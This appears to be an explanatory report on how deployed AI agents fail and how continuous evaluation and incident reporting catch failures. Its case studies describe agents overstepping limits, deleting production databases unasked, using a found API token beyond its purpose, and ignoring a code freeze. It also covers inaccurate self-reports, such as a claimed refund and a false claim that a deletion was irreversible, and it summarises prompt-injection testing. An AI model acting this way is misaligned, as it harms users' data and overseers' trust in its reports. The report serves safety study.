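# Real-world failures of AI agents and how continuous evaluation supports safe scaling

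## What a deployed agent is and how it is tested

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using other software. It can search a database, edit files, send messages or move money. It reads the result of each action before producing the next one, whereas a chatbot answers a question and then waits. Companies now use agents to write code, deal with customers and handle back-office work, often for long stretches with nobody watching. Some of these agents have failed in use. Continuous evaluation is meant to catch such failures early by testing an agent whenever it is changed and continuing to check it once it is running on live systems.

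Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes between two kinds of systems that use language models, workflows and agents. In a workflow, a programmer writes the sequence of steps in advance and the model carries out each one. In an agent, the model's output determines which step comes next, which makes agents harder to test because nobody can list the possible paths beforehand. The guide recommends agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps is hard to predict, but warns that they cost more and that their errors can compound.

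### The agent loop

Most agents run on the same short loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else, including supplying the model's instructions, tools, memory and permissions. A run starts when the harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

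The agent's message to the user ends the run. Bolin gives the example "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and points out that a programming agent's main output is often the changed code on the user's machine. The loop he describes runs without comparing the message with the files, though a developer can add that check.

The prompt also grows with every step. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a single request may lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex therefore compacts the history once it passes a set length. The harness replaces the full record with a shorter version, and the model continues from that.

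### A refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent has three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and message the customer. Its instructions allow refunds of up to $100 within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the run goes as follows.

| Step | Tool call | Result returned to the model | Refunds in the shop's database |
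|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 4471 | Delivered six days ago, $38, card payment | None |
| 2 | Issue a refund of $38 on order 4471 | "Request accepted" | None |
| 3 | Send message: "Refund issued. You will see $38 in three to five days." | "Message sent" | None |

The payment service queued the request, then rejected it because the card had expired. It wrote the rejection to a log that the agent has no tool to read, and no tool call returned an error. The customer received a polite, specific message even though the database has no record of a refund.

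A chatbot that got the refund policy wrong would have misinformed the customer, but an agent's mistakes can also change things outside the conversation. Some of those changes are hard or impossible to reverse. The shop may never recover money it sends to the wrong account, and it cannot unsend a message. An agent also uses the result of each step in the next, so if the lookup had returned another customer's order, the amount, the refund and the message would all have been based on the wrong record. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, draws the same contrast with single-answer models and adds that people tend to oversee agents intermittently rather than at every step.

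### Tasks, trials and graders

The terms used here for testing the refund agent follow Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is one test with defined inputs and success criteria. In this case, the inputs are the broken kettle and the expired card, and the criteria describe what should happen. A trial is one attempt at the task. The trace is the full record of that attempt, including messages, tool calls, results and, where available, the model's reasoning. The outcome is the actual state of the world afterwards. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader decides whether the trial passed, and can be code, another model or a person.

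A grader that read only the agent's messages would pass the kettle run, while one that queried the refunds table would fail it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark that grades an agent much like this one by checking the database. Its simulated shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders, a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change data. A second language model plays the customer. At the end of each conversation, the grader checks whether the database matches the single correct end state and whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the trial's score is the product of the two, so a courteous conversation scores 0 if the data are wrong. The benchmark's 2024 scores are long out of date, but its design is still in use. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking how well graders work, draws its customer-service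 runs from τ-bench's 115 retail tasks.

Grading only the outcome can miss policy violations, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Their policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it makes a return. An agent that makes the correct return without asking still passes, and the violation shows up only in the trace. Anthropic's sketch of a grader for a refund agent uses both the outcome and the trace. It checks that the database lists the refund as processed, and also that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the amount to $100 or less.

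A developer learns little from one trial per task, because the same model can produce different text from the same prompt. Yao and colleagues proposed measuring consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If an agent passes c of n trials, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. An agent that passes nine trials out of ten has an estimated pass^3 of 84/120, or 70%. The benchmark's figure is the average of these estimates over all tasks. A shop should care more about pass^k than the plain success rate, since each customer gets one attempt and expects it to work.

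### The system under test

An agent's test score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness determines what the model sees, which tools it has, what happens after an error and when the run stops, and changing these can move scores a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol on a public set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 13.3% in the benchmark's official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages as the history grew. It scored 38.3% when the reasoning was kept and the history was compacted instead. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has since measured a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this later model scored 62.7% in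 a plain harness and 98.6% in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features, at the same reasoning setting.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models in four harnesses on a benchmark that grades the final state of a database. This benchmark is closer to handling refunds than puzzle games are. Changing only the harness moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the ranking of the models. Each pairing of model and harness covered only 15 tasks, so the largest shift amounts to four tasks.

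Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, claim that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often accounts for more of the variation in scores than the model does. In one of their examples, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, when run in a common harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, than in the common one. Comparisons of leaderboard entries like these show that the harness can have a large effect, but they are weaker evidence of how large the effect usually is.

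A broader analysis gives the claim only partial support. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined almost 30,000 runs across nine benchmarks and found no clear evidence that either the model or the harness affected overall scores more. They estimated an 84% probability that the harness had more effect than the model on which particular tasks were solved. The second finding is more worrying for the shop, because an updated harness could leave the refund agent's average score unchanged and still break its handling of expired cards.

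Hardy and colleagues also calculated how well each benchmark's rankings would hold up if the test were repeated. Their coefficient is σ²(signal) / (σ²(signal) + σ²(noise)), where the signal is the lasting difference between the things being ranked and the noise is everything else that can reorder them. For fixed combinations of model and harness, it was between 0.935 and 0.994. For models alone, across different harnesses, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and unlimited similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. Agent tests therefore do best at comparing complete systems, which is the comparison a company deploying one needs. Reliability was substantially lower for the scores themselves than for the rankings, and a shop needs a reliable score to know whether its agent fails once in a hundred refunds or once in a thousand.

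Permissions are also part of the tested system. The shop can enforce its $100 limit through an instruction to the agent or through a check inside the refund tool that rejects anything larger. The two look the same in every trial where the model follows the instruction. τ-bench contains both kinds of rule. Its tools reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but the airline version relies on the agent to work out baggage allowances correctly. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of agents that take more privilege than a task requires, concludes that enforcement must happen outside the model, at the point of the tool call. Somebody still has to check which tools that enforcement covers. Bolin explains that in Codex, the sandbox that restricts file and network access applies to the built-in command tool, while tools from outside servers must supply their own limits.

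Tests under attack also show that results depend on the harness. *HarnessRisk* (2026) covers 14 combinations of model and harness, and its safety ranking of the models changed markedly from one harness to another. A result therefore holds only for the model, harness and permissions tested, and it soon goes out of date. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, avoids commercial harnesses because they change between releases, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce. A shop can't avoid them, so if its supplier updates the harness in March, the test results from February no longer describe the agent it is using.

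### Four senses of scaling

"Scaling" an agent can mean more users, wider permissions, longer unattended runs or more agents at once. Evidence that an agent is ready for one of these changes may do little to show that it is ready for another.

Rare failures become routine as an agent serves more users. If one refund in a thousand goes wrong, a shop that handles 150 refunds a day has about one bad case a week, while a shop that handles 20,000 has about twenty a day. This is why Yao and colleagues asked for consistency across millions of interactions. More users also bring requests that the test suite has never contained.

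Wider permissions make the worst case more harmful, even if the number of conversations stays the same. For example, the shop might raise the refund limit from $100 to $1,000, or add a tool that changes a customer's bank details. The existing tests don't cover the new tool, so passing them doesn't show that the agent uses it safely.

When the agent runs unattended for longer, people find its mistakes later. Suppose it processes 400 returns overnight instead of handling one conversation at a time. If it misreads the policy at return 12, the error can affect the next 388 before staff discover it in the morning.

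Running several agents at once can cause failures even when no single agent makes a mistake. For example, a customer might complain by both email and chat, and a separate copy of the refund agent might handle each complaint. Both copies check the order before either has issued a refund, so both issue one. The shop pays twice, although each agent's trace looks correct on its own. A test suite that runs one agent at a time against a fresh database will never reproduce this failure.

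### The loop of continuous evaluation

Continuous evaluation combines testing before release with monitoring afterwards. Developers first run the agent through a suite of tasks on a copy of the shop's systems. If the results are good enough, they release the new version to a small share of customers first (a canary release). Monitoring then tracks the live runs and, among other things, compares the agent's reports with the database records. If the agent reported a refund that never happened, the team recreates the situation as a test task, including the expired card and the "request accepted" message, and every later version has to pass it. Anthropic's guide to agent tests recommends much the same arrangement, but notes that tests can give false confidence when they differ from real use and that monitoring finds a problem only after it has affected someone.

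Much of this comes from ordinary software engineering. In continuous integration, which the Extreme Programming movement popularised in the late 1990s, developers often merge their changes into a shared codebase, and an automated test suite runs each time. Many teams also write a new test for every bug they fix, so that the bug cannot return unnoticed. Anthropic borrows this vocabulary and says teams should maintain agent tests as routinely as unit tests, the small checks for individual pieces of code. The live half of the loop resembles post-market surveillance in medicine, though this is more a parallel than a documented influence. A drug trial with a few thousand patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 50,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme to do this in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster. Agents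 fit neither model exactly. A conventional program mostly gives the same output for the same input, so one run of a test is usually enough, but an agent's result is a rate over several trials. And while a drug keeps its formula after approval, an agent's model or harness may change within weeks, which makes its safety record in live use partly out of date.

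## What the public record of failures shows and what it leaves out

Agents have no close counterpart to the Yellow Card scheme. Most of what outsiders know about agent failures comes from news reports, security advisories, court filings and public bug trackers. Several research groups sorted through this material in 2026. Their collections help explain how agents fail, and teams can use them to write tests, but they don't show how often agents fail.

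### Realized harm and demonstrated capability

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled the most detailed collection devoted to agents, *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vendor advisories, press reports and academic demonstrations, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Every record must have a retrievable source and a supporting verbatim quotation. Each record covers one event or campaign, so malicious software that reached thousands of machines counts the same as one user's lost files.

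The registry separates realized harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database, which counts as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking anything. Kumar and colleagues class this attack as demonstrated capability because it worked on a real product but they found no documented harm to a customer.

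The catalogue also records how each event became public, which closely tracks whether it was labeled as harmful. Most records came from researchers, who reported 199 vulnerabilities through responsible disclosure and produced 86 research demonstrations. Only five of those 285 records involve realized harm. Of the 110 attacks or attempted attacks seen in live use, 92 caused harm. The remaining 92 records are safety failures, which no adversary triggered, and 87 of them caused harm. These failures include agents running destructive commands or publishing material nobody had asked them to publish.

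The figure of 92 overstates the evidence about language-model agents, because the registry also covers physical machines that run on other kinds of AI. These machines account for 44 of the 92, by the paper's own counts. In another ten, the system did not itself take the harmful action. The remaining 38 are safety failures in which a generative system acted, and harm occurred in 34 of them.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. They list Anaconda, a software company, as their affiliation, and the project page is on the website of Enkrypt AI, a security vendor. They also use the registry to generate scenarios for their own attack tests, so a finding that existing tests miss documented failures benefits them commercially. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking them, so nobody has measured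 how closely two independent coders would agree. However, the paper publishes enough of its counts for readers to redo the main calculations.

### What people could see, stop or undo

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked at failures from the perspective of the people involved. They started with 3,754 entries in two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and searched for known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They then dropped duplicates, cases without an actual agent or failure, and failures that did not arise between an agent and people, which left 695 incidents. In a random sample of 280 entries that the search had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 incidents.

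Wang and colleagues define "agent" broadly. In 453 of the incidents, a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, and many of these incidents concern ordinary chatbots. In the other 242, which they call high autonomy, the system made and carried out decisions while people delegated, approved or watched. The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, and one incident can fall under several.

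| Failure mode | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Origin of information was unclear | 184 | 40 |
| Error went unnoticed until it affected later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| People did not know an AI was acting, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| User could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
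| Failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Behaviour drifted over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| User came to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 |
| Old permissions spread to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| Attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or correct the harm | 22 | 20 |
| User could not see what the agent was doing | 19 | 19 |

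At high autonomy, the most common failure was an agent exceeding its task. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The columns differ most on failures that people could see but had no time to stop, with 54 of the 60 occurring at high autonomy. Agents also harmed people who had never used them. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place.

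The contrast could reflect the age of the products as well as their autonomy, because the incidents span 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years. Two people coded the failure modes fairly consistently, with Cohen's kappa between 0.74 and 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when coders agree completely.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined what had halted the harm in 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Nothing had halted it in 972 of them, about 80%. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from an automatic cutoff inside the system, and the rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers. These figures are rougher than those of Wang and colleagues. Perez had two language models code the incidents, and their agreement on what had stopped the system had a kappa of only 0.46. After an audit of 24 cases on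 which the models agreed, Perez corrected five. Few of the incidents involve agents, even counting self-driving cars as Perez does, so the 80% figure mostly describes other kinds of AI.

### What developers report

Bug trackers hold many failures that never reach the news. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compares 397 failure records from research papers with 1,196 episodes from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The episodes came from 467 bug reports and proposed code changes in 229 projects. Each episode is a single fault, and one bug report can contain several. The paper sorts the failures into 65 types and notes the stage at which each occurred, the capability involved and whether the agent or something outside it was responsible.

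The failures recorded on GitHub differ greatly from those in the literature. About 77% of the GitHub failures occurred while the agent was carrying out its task, compared with 31% of those in the literature. Failures of outside tools and services made up 26% of the GitHub episodes but only 3% of the literature records. Tool misuse by the agent was also more common on GitHub, at 15% against 3%. Planning failures were more common in the literature, at 8% of records against less than 1% of the GitHub episodes.

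Li and colleagues attributed 568 of the GitHub episodes, nearly half, to causes outside the agent. A failed tool call may look the same to the user whether the agent invented an argument or the service rejected a valid one, but the cause matters for the repair. They inspected 50 failed actions and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of those 17 had external causes, and developers fixed all ten outside the agent. The agent caused the other seven, and developers fixed four of them within the agent. The payment service's late rejection and the agent's unchecked message both contributed to the kettle refund failure.

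Some of the gap between GitHub and the papers probably exists because some failures are easier to report than others. An outage produces an error message that a developer can paste into a bug report, while a poor plan may produce no error at all. The GitHub search also ended in mid-2025, and models have improved a lot since then. To test whether the categories still worked, Li and colleagues applied them to 12 studies published between July 2025 and September 2026. Of 69 further failures, 68 fitted an existing type, so the categories still seem to work, though the proportion of failures in each may have changed.

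### Failures in tests and failures in use

The failures that researchers test for overlap only partly with the ones in these collections. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers that introduce benchmarks, classify failures or audit existing tests, and sorts the failures into six clusters: faulty tool calls, poor planning under several constraints, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, safety and security problems, and flawed measurements. It is a narrative review, and many of its scores come from old models, so the clusters are more useful than the scores.

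Faulty tool calls, attacks on agents, and agents that overstep an ordinary request appear in both places. Faulty tool calls form their own cluster in the review, and Li and colleagues found 178 cases of tool misuse on GitHub. ToolEmu, a 2023 test suite that uses a language model to simulate tools, includes vague instructions to check whether the agent acts on a harmful assumption. The egg purchase is a mild real-world example of this failure.

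Planning failures turn up mainly in tests. A benchmark can check a travel plan against every constraint the traveller gave, but a traveller who gets a bad plan may fix it without reporting it. Li and colleagues found only eight planning failures on GitHub, but this low count is weak evidence that agents plan well. Poor coordination between agents is also better documented in tests. Wang and colleagues left out failures that happened entirely among agents unless the consequences reached people, so their collection cannot show how common those failures are.

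The test literature covers several failures found in use only slightly or not at all. None of the six clusters is devoted to outages or changed interfaces, even though failures of outside services are the most common type on GitHub. Wang and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks fix the user's role in advance. Such benchmarks can't measure whether a person would have noticed the problem in time or managed to stop the agent. Albayaydh and colleagues add that safety tests generally check for harm to the person giving instructions, which would miss the harm to the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list.

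Kumar and colleagues examined one test suite, InjecAgent, in more detail. It tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working on another task. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacker instructions, for a total of 1,054 cases. In each case, the hidden instruction is in the result of a tool call.

The registry divides agent systems into twelve attack surfaces, the parts through which an incident can occur. Kumar and colleagues matched InjecAgent's tools to these surfaces and found that its 1,054 cases cover three: 434 involve enterprise assistants, 434 involve browser agents and 186 involve coding agents. No case covers the other nine, which include memory stores, multi-agent systems and plug-ins. An attacker triggers every case, so none resembles the registry's 92 safety failures.

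InjecAgent is meant to test only this one attack, so its narrow coverage isn't a flaw, but a team can't treat a pass as general evidence of safety. The audit is weaker evidence about agent testing as a whole, because it covers a single suite and ToolEmu already looks for harm without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for harm of this kind by varying the workload, stored data, permissions and recovery conditions without adding hostile content. For the refund agent, the payment service could go down halfway through a refund, or another member of staff could change the order record during the run.

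### Why no collection yields a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. The shop can calculate one for its refund agent because it can count both the refunds attempted and the ones that went wrong. The public collections contain only failures, with no count of the total runs by deployed agents, so the registry's 184 records of realized harm could have come from ten million runs or ten billion.

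The count of failures is also incomplete, and nobody knows by how much. A company that catches a mistake internally has little reason to publish it, and a failure that nobody notices can't enter a database. The repositories also differ in which publicly reported cases they include. When Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title, they found 20 in one repository and 16 in the other, but only six in both. Most of the reporting is in English. Combining the repositories would not produce a complete count, because they share some sources and count different things.

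Records of the failures that do become public often lack important details. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't mention whether any safeguard worked. The level of tool access is unknown in all 487. According to Wang and colleagues, neither of their repositories records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input or whether anyone could reverse the result. A company deciding whether to require approval for refunds would want to know all of this, as well as how often approval had prevented a failure, but news outlets rarely report on safeguards that work.

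A few prolific sources can also shift the totals. Of the 336 registry records in which a generative system acted, 24% involve realized harm. Embrace the Red, an independent security-research site, is the first source for 75 of those 336 records. Without them, the share rises to 31%, and without records from the ten largest sources, it rises to 40%. Kumar and colleagues compare their registry to NASA's system for voluntary aviation safety reports. NASA warns that its system cannot show how often incidents happen.

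Realized harm appears in 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems and 8% of those on assistants. These shares don't establish that a fully autonomous agent has a 54% chance of causing harm, or that autonomy makes an agent more than six times as dangerous. Splitting the same 336 records by how they became public shows why.

| Level of autonomy | All records with realized harm | Live attacks and safety failures | Disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations |
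|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval required | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Nearly all the records on assistants come from researchers who found a weakness before it hurt anyone. More than half of the records on fully autonomous systems come from attacks and accidents in live use, where harm is often the reason the event became public. Among live events alone, harm occurred in six of seven cases involving assistants and 30 of 33 involving fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the groups in their full catalogue to give each the same mix of disclosure routes, the share of cases with realized harm was 42% for assistants, 41% for systems that require approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully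 autonomous ones.

The 54% can also change even if the agents don't. If a security team published 40 new harmless demonstrations against fully autonomous systems, the share would fall from 32 of 59 to 32 of 99, or 32%. Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but testing that would require knowing how many times comparable agents were run at each level of autonomy.

### What reporting duties could add

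Mandatory reporting would reduce selective disclosure, because companies would no longer choose which serious failures to report. The EU's AI Act places two relevant duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include some used in areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains.

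The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment, as well as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template, and aims to align the scheme with the OECD's international incident monitor. Common definitions would make reports easier to compare and duplicates easier to spot.

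The Commission expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then. Many agents will fall outside it even afterwards. For example, an ordinary refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

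Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models face separate reporting deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. These reports could supply details that news coverage lacks, but they go to regulators and may not become public.

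Article 72 could do more than Article 73 to produce a failure rate, because a provider that monitors performance throughout a system's life could record successful runs as well as failures. But the Act doesn't require the provider to publish those figures, so outsiders would still depend on regulators or the provider to release them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers loss of control of a model only where it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from catastrophic risks and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. An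 agent that deleted a company's database without injuring anyone would normally fall outside the reporting duty. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymised annual summaries.

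## Destructive tool calls and excess permissions

Several developers have lost a live database because an agent ran one command. The people who lost the data and the companies that hosted it have published far more detailed accounts than the incident collections provide, but they have an interest in where the blame falls.

### Four kinds of tool misuse

An agent can choose the wrong tool, call the right tool with a wrong argument (a value such as an order number or a file path), act in the wrong environment, or do something nobody asked for. An environment is one copy of a system. Companies usually keep production, the copy customers use, separate from staging, where developers test changes.

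The refund agent would be using the wrong tool if it issued a refund when the customer had only asked about one. It would be using a wrong argument if it refunded order 4417 instead of 4471. It would be acting in the wrong environment if it sent real money during a rehearsal. It would be taking an action nobody asked for if it also refunded a second order that the customer never mentioned.

Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory in August 2026 while testing safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The article points to a variable collision. The agent's code used the same variable for the test and the cleanup, so the cleanup command received the wrong target.

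A month later, a Claude Code agent deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes, according to TechRadar's *I broke something*. Its user had told it to copy a set of files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. The old test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location on the computer, and the agent's cleanup followed them to the live files.

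One call can fall under several of these types, but each type needs a different fix. A check on arguments can reject a file path outside the working folder. Separate passwords for staging and production can stop a call from reaching the wrong environment. Neither measure helps much when a call is correctly formed and permitted but nobody wanted it.

### The PocketOS deletion

On a Friday afternoon in April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Some of them cannot open their shops without it, according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026). PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted an account on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Railway, which hosted the database, published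 its own.

The incident began in staging, where the login details in one part of the system did not match those another part expected. Reports differ on why the agent was working on this mismatch. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds* describes fixing it as the assigned task. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* mentions only that the agent found it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the incident to a misinterpreted routine task. Nobody had asked for a deletion, which Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

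The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that held the data, and creating a new one. It needed a Railway API token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, so it searched the code and found one in a file unrelated to its task. In a passage quoted by The Daily WTF, Crane writes that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab largely agrees. The token had account scope, the widest access Railway offers, and he concedes that Railway's design made this the easiest kind to create.

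The agent then sent a single request containing the token, the volume's identifier and the command to delete it. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, in nine seconds by Crane's account. If the deletion had been made through Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, it would have waited 48 hours, and PocketOS could have cancelled it in that time. Requests sent directly by software had no such delay. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee explained that deletions of this kind were immediate and permanent. A person or an ordinary script, rather than an AI agent, may have requested that earlier deletion.

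Crane reported that the volume's backups were also gone. According to The Zambian Observer, PocketOS spent more than 30 hours recovering from an older backup and rebuilt recent records from payment emails and calendars. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* put the estimated loss at three months of data. Abdelwahab, however, says Railway recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. He says the deletion cascaded to the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard. He adds that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site.

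These accounts may describe different days. PocketOS could have worked from the older backup until Railway restored the rest. The Verge also reports an eventual recovery, but the claim that every record was restored comes from Railway.

### Five other cases

The evidence for the other cases varies in quality. Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells the Replit deletion of July 2025. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* links an Amazon outage to the company's Kiro agent, but Amazon denies that AI was the cause. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* is a first-hand post-mortem by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), who founded the course site DataTalks.Club. The Supabase case rests on one developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) summarises in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил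 о своей ошибке*. The loss of a season of a Swedish television show may not have involved an agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relies on a newspaper's unnamed sources, and the broadcaster contradicts them.

| Case | Obstacle met | Permission held | Confirmation required | Reversibility | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
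| Replit, July 2025 | A code freeze | Could delete the live database | User had said to change nothing, but the deletion went through | Reversible, though the agent said it was not | User rolled back and recovered the data |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Unclear | The engineer's own, wider than expected | No second person's approval | Unclear | Interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |
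| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Duplicate resources that the agent failed to remove individually | Could create and destroy production infrastructure | None | Command deleted the database and its snapshots | Amazon restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours |
| Supabase, July 2026 | Problems in the database's structure | Direct access to the live database | None | Partial, from backups | Developer restored 96 pages and rebuilt 21 |
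| Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, October 2026 (agent's role disputed) | Unclear | Access to the production server, according to unnamed sources | Unclear | Backup failed | Editors must start again from raw footage |

Grigorev was moving a second website into the infrastructure that ran DataTalks.Club, which would save him $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code had recommended keeping them separate. He used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and lists everything it manages in a state file. He had changed computers and left that file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and began building duplicates. Fortune (2026) calls this setup mistake the root cause.

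Grigorev stopped the run and told the agent to remove only the duplicates. He then copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources, but the agent replaced the current file with the old one. When it could not finish removing the duplicates individually, it switched to Terraform's destroy command, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. By then the file listed the real database, network and servers. Grigorev saw the agent's message proposing the command and let it run, because using Terraform to remove what Terraform had built seemed logical. Two and a half years of student work was gone from the site until Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he could not see.

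In the Supabase case, an agent wiped a live database with a command meant only to make a comparison. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal project on Supabase, a hosting service, and allowed it to fix problems by itself. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database tool, that compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a shadow database, a disposable one that, according to Prisma, it wipes without asking at the start of every run. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so it both passed a wrong argument and acted on the wrong environment.

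Prisma reset all 22 tables, including user accounts and reviews. Two tables disappeared entirely because the agent used outdated files that did not include them. According to Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования*, the harm was small because the project had almost no users and the developer could regenerate the lost pages. The developer also said that Claude had suggested the prompt that led to the deletion.

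The Swedish case is the weakest evidence about agents. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had let an agent onto its server and that the agent had erased the edited season. The broadcaster, TV4, first said it knew nothing of this explanation. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4's programme director then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, and that TV4 later announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, not AI. TV4 has kept the details of that investigation private, but it acknowledges that Mastiff's backups failed and has moved the premiere from November to 2027.

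### Amazon's denial

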